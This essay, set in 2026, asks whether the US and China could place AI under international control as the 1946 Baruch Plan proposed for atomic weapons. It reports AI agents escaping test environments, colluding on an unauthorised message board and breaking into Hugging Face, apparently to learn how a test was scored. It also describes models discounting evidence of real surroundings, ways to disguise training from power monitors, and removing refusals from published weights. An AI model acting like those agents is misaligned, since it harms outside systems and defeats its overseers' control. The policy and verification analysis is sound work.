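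In the June episode, private ownership did not stop Washington from acting quickly against a leading company. A president who wanted to promise China a slower pace of releases could probably deliver it for a while. Governments have also bound private firms by treaty before. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, visit commercial chemical plants.

But withdrawing a model from customers is a small concession compared with what Baruch offered. The company still has the weights, the computers and the people who can build the next model, and it can still use the withdrawn model for research. A rival worried about automated research would gain very little from a promise to stop sales. It would want American companies to stop training stronger systems and stop using them in secret. Export controls are poorly suited to that because they concern what reaches foreigners.

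Handing over the lead would be harder still. If the United States had given its bombs and plutonium to an international authority, it would no longer have had them, but a company that hands over a model's weights can keep a copy, and nobody can prove that the last copy is gone. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that governments find physical things far easier to control than nonphysical ones. Vermeer was particularly wary of using encryption as a model. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption software in the 1990s, then largely gave up as the software spread. Most proposals for an AI treaty concentrate on chips because physical things are easier to control.

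The two governments would also have to agree on how much the lead is worth. An American official who believes Cotra's extrapolation may think the country is months away from a decisive advantage and demand enormous concessions. A Chinese official who expects China to remain its usual eight months behind will offer very little. Groves's mistaken forecast of a twenty-year monopoly may have caused the same difficulty in 1946, but the American official could be right about AI.

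### Would rivals let the leader win?

A rival that takes the possibility seriously could also try to stop the leader by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that this threat could keep the peace. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

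They argue that a state about to build superintelligence will either dominate everyone else or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. A rival has reason to prevent both outcomes. It could hack the project to spoil its training runs or, if that failed, attack the data centres and their power supply. A leader that expected this would gain nothing by racing for dominance, so it would hold back. Hatz notes that the strategy also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors and using AI to make the United States more competitive.

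If they are right, no lead in AI could work like the atomic monopoly, because the leader would never have the chance to finish. Mutual vulnerability might make a treaty easier to reach, as Boudreaux and colleagues think it did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But they doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an understanding of what stability would mean.

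Three RAND analysts, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Under mutual assured destruction, a government can wait because it will still be able to retaliate after an attack. To stop a superintelligence project, it has to strike before the project succeeds, and the target is a nuclear power that has not attacked anyone. Such a strike is closer to the preventive war that the United States declined to fight against the Soviet bomb programme, when the Soviet Union could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

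Jason Ross Arnold raised a different problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state can sabotage only what it can see, and it might miss a real bid for dominance or respond to a false alarm by attacking. The CIA's misjudgement of the Soviet bomb programme supports this worry. Large data centres are easier to find than a Soviet uranium mine was, and Epoch AI could estimate Horinger's capacity from outside. But a data centre that answers customers' questions looks much the same as one that is automating AI research.

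The threat could also encourage what it is meant to prevent, because a government that expects sabotage may hide its most important work, spread it over many sites or bury it. Its rival would then have less information and more reason to strike early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that an unrestrained race is dangerous too. Sabotage seems a more credible way to delay a project than war, because a state can do it quietly and deny it. But it could probably only delay the project, since the company would still have its researchers and could start again from a saved copy of the model.

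## Has AI produced alarm that rival governments share?

A government has reason to want international control of AI if it fears something that its rival also fears. If it fears only its rival's AI, it has good reason to sabotage that AI or to build its own faster. By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had both said that humans must keep control of AI and had agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither had offered to limit its own AI in return for limits on the other's.

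### What would count as shared alarm?

Officials express concern about AI for many reasons, so concern alone is poor evidence of shared alarm. For alarm to create an opportunity for international control, rival governments have to notice the same event and see it as a danger to all of them. At least one of them then has to offer to accept binding limits. That offer is the best evidence of sincerity because the government can lose something by making it.

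The events of 1945 only partly meet the test of alarm shared by rival governments. Every government noticed Hiroshima, and the United States later offered to hand its bombs to an international authority. But Stalin does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructive power, and he responded with a crash programme to build his own. The three governments that signed the Agreed Declaration that November were wartime allies, not rivals. AI could therefore fail the test in 2026 and still have produced about as much shared alarm as the bomb did.

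### The incidents of 2026

*America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, published in The Economist in May, describes how rival states reacted in the spring to Claude Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic. Chinese state media were sceptical at first but then wrote of its "unprecedented cyber-attack capabilities", and a Russian broadcaster called it "worse than a nuclear bomb". The alarm was mostly about what an American company could do, much as the Soviet Union had reason to be alarmed by an American bomb.

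The summer's incidents were different because AI companies lost control of their own systems. In mid-July Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets, said that an autonomous AI system had broken into its computers. The system had taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face did not know whose model was behind it. On 21 July OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models had escaped from their test environment during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

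METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, investigated at OpenAI's request. METR found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

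OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models' behavior was misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks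 recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN in August and *The Indian Express* in September.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot for us and the world" and said that many other models would soon be able to do the same (ITPro, *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*). But Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said that the agent had not "gone rogue" but had cheated to do what OpenAI asked (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*).

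Both can be right. A system that will break into a company to do better on a test is dangerous even if it is not trying to rebel. But a government that accepts Woodward's description may see a badly run test, which the company that ran it can fix by itself, and have no reason to negotiate with anyone.

### Pauses, lawsuits and state laws

OpenAI was among the first to act. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). After another research model gained limited access to the internet in September, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its most advanced training now runs without a live internet connection,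 and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

Idle computers are expensive, so the pauses suggest real concern inside the company, but they were short. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, they grow by only about 7 percent in eleven days, the length of the second pause. A company can accept a delay that small without asking its competitors to stop too.

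In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, November 2026).

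Several states also regulate the largest developers, though much of this work came before the summer's incidents:

- California's SB 53 has required published safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports within 15 days since January 2026.
- Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). It became law in July, too early for the break-in to have prompted it.
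- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These measures may well make American companies more careful. They resemble the first step of Kokotajlo's preferred approach, which is to regulate at home and then invite China to join. But the state laws require reports and audits without slowing anyone down, and neither California nor New York can negotiate with China. The lawsuit and the subpoenas treat the incidents as the fault of particular companies, so a foreign government has nothing to respond to.

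### What did Washington and Beijing agree?

Official talks between the United States and China on AI safety had stopped for two years, according to a September Bloomberg column that Jewish World Review reprinted. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in mid-May, the two governments agreed to resume them. The agreement came two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, so fear of more capable models such as Mythos is more likely to have prompted it than any accident.

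Expectations were low for Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Washington in September. On September 24, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), so Trump's account of China's position was incomplete at best.

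By 26 September the United States and China had both announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which use almost the same words but give the talks different names. The White House called them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the Chinese State Council called them the AI Dialogue. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the American name does not mean the two sides had agreed to discuss AI far beyond human ability.

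In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

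Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both favoured some minimum guardrails but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no agreed safety mechanism. Trump also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could stifle AI.

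The most definite result came the next day, when Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The promise is sensible, but neither government gave up much by making it, since neither is likely to want software to start a war on its behalf. Compliance is also hard to check, because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision or just approved what a computer recommended.

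None of this is an offer to accept binding limits. The incident channel comes closest, because a government that uses it must admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival. But unless the two sides have privately agreed which incidents must be reported, each can choose when to stay silent.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (July 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote that binding, enforceable agreements were "probably not possible right now". He proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and shares what would help the other do the same. For example, if a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

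Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's promises. He thinks experts can tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, and that this helps keep each side from assuming the worst. He also insists that the talks must not become a trade of Chinese safety measures for American chips, because a half-hearted concession would not make anything safer.

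Parallel safety is a realistic programme for 2026, and the agreements so far closely resemble it. It is almost the reverse of the Baruch Plan, which was a bargain throughout. It works only for measures that a country would want to take even if no other country did. It gives a government no reason to give up a lead, and Sheehan accepts that it may be insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

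### The Chinese and British proposals

China has proposed broader schemes of its own. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023 called for international cooperation on AI risks but opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi again called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026.

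Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that international discussion often overlooks this openness to dialogue, and that experts from both countries are still talking seriously about the risks. The Chinese proposals may well be sincere, but they would also suit a country that is behind, since shared standards and open access to technology would help it catch up. The Soviet Union likewise favoured the disarmament proposal that required it to give up the least in 1946. None of these three Chinese proposals is a specific offer to stop or limit Chinese development if the United States does the same.

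Britain made the most ambitious proposal of the year. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his speech *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), he warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

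Burnham's diagnosis is close to what shared alarm would require, because a self-improving AI would threaten every country. But the strongest models belong to American companies, so Britain is asking others to make most of the sacrifice. When Attlee signed the Agreed Declaration in 1945, the leader of the country with the bomb signed it too. Burnham also seems to want international principles before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), although a parliamentary committee had called for a law in September. If other governments also wait, none will legislate first.

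### Are people frightened?

Americans are worried about AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast". A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) draws that conclusion from a comparison of five surveys.

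The Quinnipiac figure is not comparable to the one from the summer of 1946, when far fewer Americans, a quarter, admitted to being worried about the bomb. The 1946 interviewers asked people how worried they were themselves. The Quinnipiac question first described a danger, and the figure includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned about it. People can agree that a danger is concerning when it is described to them and rarely think about it again.

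The polls suggest that an American president could now slow AI down without defying public opinion, whereas a halt in bomb production would have been unpopular in 1946. But people who say AI is moving "too fast" might not want to slow down if they thought China would overtake the United States.

Alarm is also uneven around the world. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In earlier years Ipsos asked about products and services that use AI, so the nervousness may be more about jobs or fraud than about extinction. The pattern is still discouraging for a treaty between the United States and China. According to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, more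 like nuclear power than a nuclear weapon. A government that expects growth from AI will want a good reason to slow it down.

### Is the alarm building or wearing off?

On a hopeful reading, many small shocks can produce the shared alarm that Hiroshima produced at once. In May the two governments had no official talks on AI safety, and by late November they had a dialogue, an incident channel and a promise about military decisions. In eight weeks, Trump went from wanting to leave AI exactly where it was to favouring minimum guardrails. OpenAI also paused more of its work in September than in August, even though the September incident seems to have been much smaller than the attack on Hugging Face. On this reading, each step makes the next one easier, and if a serious accident happens in 2027, the officials discussing it by phone will already know each other.

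On the other reading, people treat each incident separately. California blames OpenAI and Washington blames China. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States had tightened its limits on chip sales three days before the leaders met. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) observed in September that each country sees the other as the problem. This kind of alarm speeds up a race. Analysts told CBS News, in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026), that the competition might drive humanity "off a cliff", but officials who believe the rival is the danger will take that warning as a reason to hurry.

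A lot depends on how each incident affects the next, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose, for illustration, that the first of ten successive incidents has a 5 percent chance of leading the two governments to limit AI together.

| If an incident fails to produce a deal, the next one's chance | Chance of a deal after ten incidents |
|--|--|
| Rises by a fifth, because worry accumulates | 76 percent |
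| Stays the same | 40 percent |
| Falls by a fifth, because people get used to it | 20 percent |

In the last case, even an endless series of incidents would not raise the total above about 22 percent, so more incidents would not necessarily make a deal likely.

Half a year of evidence cannot settle which row is right. The diplomatic steps of 2026 fit the first row, and they go further than many observers expected after two years of silence. But so far nothing the two governments have agreed to has required much sacrifice, and when Trump had to choose between guardrails and the American lead, he protected the lead. I would put more weight on the second row until one government offers a real concession, such as a pause in training larger models.

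### No world war and no ruined city

Other governments could see the destruction of Hiroshima in photographs and did not have to rely on American accounts of it. Chinese officials who want to know what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face depend largely on American accounts. The evidence consists of more than 17,000 recorded computer events, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page outside analysis whose dates OpenAI chose.

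The political setting is also different. In 1945 governments had just come through a war that killed tens of millions of people, and they were building the United Nations to prevent another. By 2026 no comparable shock had made governments willing to rebuild the international order, and the American president openly opposed global rules for AI. Zaidi and Dafoe consider a sense of international crisis important for radical proposals, and that sense was much weaker in 2026.

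But the postwar mood produced only a commission and a serious American offer, and the war left two huge armies facing each other in Europe. Truman and Stalin never met after Potsdam, while Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and planned a fourth meeting for December. Still, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts thought new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain relations.

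The break-ins of 2026 showed that AI companies could not always control what they had built, which gives every owner of AI a reason to be afraid. Hiroshima was in this respect a weaker source of shared alarm, because it showed that the bomb worked and so naturally made rivals want one. But the break-ins also showed that hundreds of AI agents could work together to break into a company, and military planners may be more interested in that capability than in the loss of control.

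The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in April 1986 may be a better comparison than Hiroshima. It was an accident, it spread radiation over several countries, and monitors in Sweden detected the radiation before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Five months later, governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which obliges its members to report accidents whose radiation could harm other states. The convention was much narrower than the Baruch Plan, but it was binding, and rivals agreed on it quickly because they feared the same thing.

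The US–China incident channel has a similar purpose but no published legal duty behind it. A hacking attack by an escaped model is also harder to identify than a radioactive cloud, because it can look exactly like an attack that a government ordered. If an American model damaged a Chinese power grid, Washington would use the channel to say that the damage was accidental, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that.

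## Could an international authority control AI as the 1946 plan would have controlled uranium?

An incident channel relies on what each government chooses to report. The planners of 1946 wanted an authority that could check for itself, and several recent proposals would create one for AI. Such an authority could probably keep track of the largest data centres, because very few factories make the chips inside them and the buildings are hard to hide. Small data centres would be much harder to find, and each year smaller ones can do work that used to need a large one.

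### Chips instead of uranium

The consultants built their plan around uranium because every bomb depends on it. Most proposals for AI would control advanced chips instead, since training a leading model takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a narrow supply chain in which TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and three firms make the special memory they need.

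An authority could track each new chip from the factory to a licensed data centre. If it lost track of chips, governments could halt production at a handful of plants. In this respect chips look easier to control than uranium, which was later found in places nobody had expected. But China is building its own supply chain, and most of the existing supply chain runs through Taiwan, whose status Washington and Beijing dispute.

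The chips that companies already own are a bigger problem. The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of them to an owner, but it has identified the buildings that house only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That is about 5 percent, more than three times the share that the AI Futures Project expects governments to miss. Governments can demand sales records and question staff, so they should do better than outside researchers. Still, the negotiators of 1946 had no comparable stock to search for, because the United States held nearly all the world's bomb material.

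A hidden stock also becomes more dangerous with time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt work on superintelligence. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. A bomb, by contrast, still takes kilograms of uranium or plutonium, as it did in 1945.

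Suppose that a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train today. (One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 chip.) If the threefold decline continued, the site a violator needed would shrink like this:

| Size of site, in H100-equivalents | When it would be enough | How easy it is to find |
|--|--|--|
| 100,000 | Now | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | In about 2 years | Satellites can usually spot the cooling plant |
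| 1,000 | In about 4 years | The cooling looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's |
| 100 | In about 6 years | The site fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside |

The 100,000 figure is only an illustration, and the evidence on what satellites can detect is thin. It comes from one researcher's classifier, which found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these figures hold only if nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

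A small hidden site would matter more under a treaty that stopped everyone else, because it would only have to surpass the most advanced AI systems built before the halt. In an open race, the leaders would be using the same improvements as the hidden site in much larger data centres.

### Where would the line be?

The 1946 plan reserved dangerous work for the Authority and left the rest to states and companies. MIRI's draft draws its line with the amount of arithmetic used in training, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP:

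- Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval, and inspectors watch it.
- Training above 10^24 FLOP is illegal, as is further training of an existing model above 10^23.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.

The limits fit together fairly well. Sixteen H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the threshold for the ban, so the owner of a small undeclared cluster could break the rules but would make slow progress toward a banned training run. A larger undeclared cluster would be a violation whatever its owner used it for, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plan.

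Nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training. The ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference, or about six years of progress at the threefold rate. Scher and colleagues chose the bottom of this range to leave a margin for error. Their ceiling is slightly below what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in December 2024.

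*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would draw the line mainly with a limit on computing rather than tests of what a model can do, because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, and because a limit takes effect before the model exists. It would use tests to adjust the limit, which regulators would lower when a model reached a given score with less computing than before. This is sensible, but a limit that keeps falling threefold a year will eventually reach ordinary computers.

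Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that makes training cheaper. Their draft covers research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, ways to spread training across many small sites, and more efficient chips. The 1946 plan would have restricted only research on explosives, whereas they would stop most of this work everywhere. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to catch violators. They hope this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

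Bans on AI research look like the weakest part of the draft. A uranium plant needs land, power and ore, while a better training method may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. Researchers have begun to study how to verify such bans, though *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that this work could also help people evade them.

The draft has also aged quickly. It lets people keep running existing models, which in August 2025 did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate a large part of that research, an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models have reached this point or are close to it. Inspectors would then have to find out what running models were working on, much as inspectors under the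 1946 plan would have had to find out what each reactor was for.

### Two kinds of denaturing

Chips may allow something like denaturing, the treatment that was supposed to make reactor fuel useless for bombs. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so Scher and colleagues suggest linking chips with slow cables, which would in effect limit them to running models. An inspector can check a cable more easily than a program. But, like denaturing, slow cables might only cause a delay, because an owner can replace them and better methods might make it possible to train over them.

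Published models are harder to control. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little more training. This usually takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training, far below the draft's lowest threshold. By comparison, making denatured fuel usable in weapons again would have required a separation plant.

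The Authority would have leased its fuel and kept the right to inspect it, but the publisher of a model's weights cannot get them back. An AI authority could therefore at best stop new models from appearing. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of those were public or soon would be. MIRI accepts in its draft that people will keep using these models and tries only to prevent large modifications.

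### Can a meter tell what the chips are doing?

The best recent technical work concerns large data centres that inspectors already know about. When thousands of chips train a model together, they pause about once a second to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Answering customers' questions does not produce this regular pattern.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method for following this rhythm even when it drifts. They tested it on simulated data centres with a power meter that takes at least two readings a second. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Of the eight ways of hiding training they tried, the most effective often escaped detection for five minutes,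 but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs. In small experiments, disguising training this way required roughly two to nearly four times as much computing for the same result.

Such a meter would ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy, as the American missile sensor did in the 1980s. An inspector could clamp the meter to a cable outside the operator's control, and it would reveal little about the model or its users.

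So far the evidence for the meter comes from a mathematical model of a data centre. Methods that measure the chips more closely have also done well. Kimpson and colleagues report that Gargiulo and Kulp used a fast probe on a chip's power cables to tell training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98.2 percent with the chip's own sensors, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent for the hardest workloads when disguised. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites researchers' recordings of the current that Nvidia's H200 chips drew while running training hidden inside declared customer work.

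Even a good meter would raise false alarms. The one-day test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, so an authority watching 1,000 sites would expect about one false alarm a day. Other kinds of work with a similar rhythm would also set off the meter. It cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one, so a line in its power spectrum could be disputed and would not be the clear danger signal that the consultants wanted. Inspectors would have to examine the operator's records and rerun parts of the declared work to tell whether a run was permitted.

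Chips that report on themselves could make inspection less intrusive. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that making them secure enough for this would take two to five years, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. Until then, they want existing chips either inspected on site or switched off.

### Would the authority know enough?

The consultants counted on the Authority's own laboratories to attract able scientists. An AI authority would face stronger competition for staff. Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that about 70 percent of people who earn AI doctorates now go into industry, up from about 20 percent two decades ago. Companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University counted in 2022.

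Under MIRI's proposal, a developer would have to show inspectors all the code and data before a monitored training run, and could use only methods on an approved list. The authority could then test the finished model. This might be enough while the ban on research held, because inspectors would not have to keep up with new advances. But if a secret project made a breakthrough, its researchers would know something the inspectors did not.

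An authority that did the advanced work itself would be better informed. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe such an "International Monopoly", modelled on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Their main worry is that a state could gain control of the body and exclude everyone else from its benefits, or that the body could seize power itself. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have had production plants but no bombers, whereas a body with advanced AI may not need anything like a bomber to seize power.

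### How much warning would there be?

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that before states trust any inspection system, they need to know how long it takes to discover a violation, how long the violator needs to finish, and whether others can stop the project before the violator finishes. States will also ask what position the major powers would be in if the system collapsed, and how to move from the present situation to such a system.

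The consultants counted on a year or more of warning after a seizure, but a government that seized a data centre could move much faster. Suppose it expels the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s. If 16 of these chips would take two years to reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, 100,000 working equally efficiently would take about three hours. They would reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

Crossing the limit would not immediately create a superintelligence, because MIRI deliberately set it low, though nobody knows how much more computing the violator would need. The response would still have to be quick. Under the draft, an accused state has five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours once the governing council orders a special inspection. If the whole process took a week, the data centre could do about 60 times the permitted amount of training in that time.

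Other governments could cut the site's power, sabotage it or bomb it, and restart their own training. The consultants relied on a similar threat, but it might be weaker with AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a single violation involving very advanced AI might be powerful enough to prevent retaliation.

Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning, perhaps a decade or more by MIRI's estimate. Scher and colleagues decided against it because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. The consultants made a similar choice when they kept production plants running for the sake of atomic electricity.

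### Who would own the chips, and who could say no?

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted an AI treaty that borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The proposals below are closer to the 1946 plan, although they copy different parts of it.

| | The 1946 plans | International Monopoly | MIRI's draft |
|--|--|--|--|
| What the authority controls | Uranium, thorium and dangerous plants | The supply of advanced chips, and the most advanced AI | Where chips are and what they do |
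| Who owns it | The Authority, though Baruch left mines in national hands | An international body | Existing owners, under inspection |
| How it begins | With a survey of raw materials | With control of chip supply, or through one group pulling far ahead | With a joint US–China declaration |
| Who can block what | Under Baruch, nobody can veto punishment | The major powers might each hold a key to large training runs | The United States and China can each block any council decision |

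The monopoly comes closest to the consultants' reasoning. If nobody else can build the most advanced AI, inspectors don't have to sort good training runs from bad ones. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the monopoly could begin with deliberate control over chips, or emerge from the market if costs rise until only one project can afford to continue. The United States and Europe might also pool their resources and leave everyone else behind. China would probably see that last version as an American victory, even if the project were called international.

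Under the proposed system of keys, a large training run would start only if each major power turned its key. Any one of them could therefore veto a dangerous run before it began, whereas in 1946 a veto would have protected a violator from punishment. The keys are still under study and would work only on chips fitted with a matching lock.

MIRI's draft leaves large data centres where they are and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. This arrangement is closer to Baruch's "dominion" over the mines than to the ownership the consultants proposed. Like dominion, it appeals to companies but places a burden on inspectors.

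The draft orders its steps better than either side did in 1946. It suggests starting with promises that require little sacrifice, such as not being the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids. The two governments would then exchange confidential information each year, announce large training runs in advance and test methods of inspection. The limits would take effect only after that, and both countries would declare their chips within the same 120 days, so neither would have to disarm first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, so the sacrifice would still be unequal.

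The draft is more cautious about the veto than Baruch was. Its governing council would start with two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any decision, including special inspections of suspected secret sites. China could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Even Molotov accepted in 1946 that inspectors could settle everyday matters by majority vote.

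The draft avoids this problem by letting states act alone. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", from sabotage to military strikes, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The legal basis would be the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which the American delegation also considered using in July 1946. A superpower could act this way against a small country, but it is hard to believe that a nuclear power would keep its promise not to retaliate after an air strike by another nuclear power.

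A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and then surrender its large clusters or make them permanently unusable. This rule would close a gap that worried both sides in 1946, but it would be hard to enforce against the United States or China, the members that matter most.

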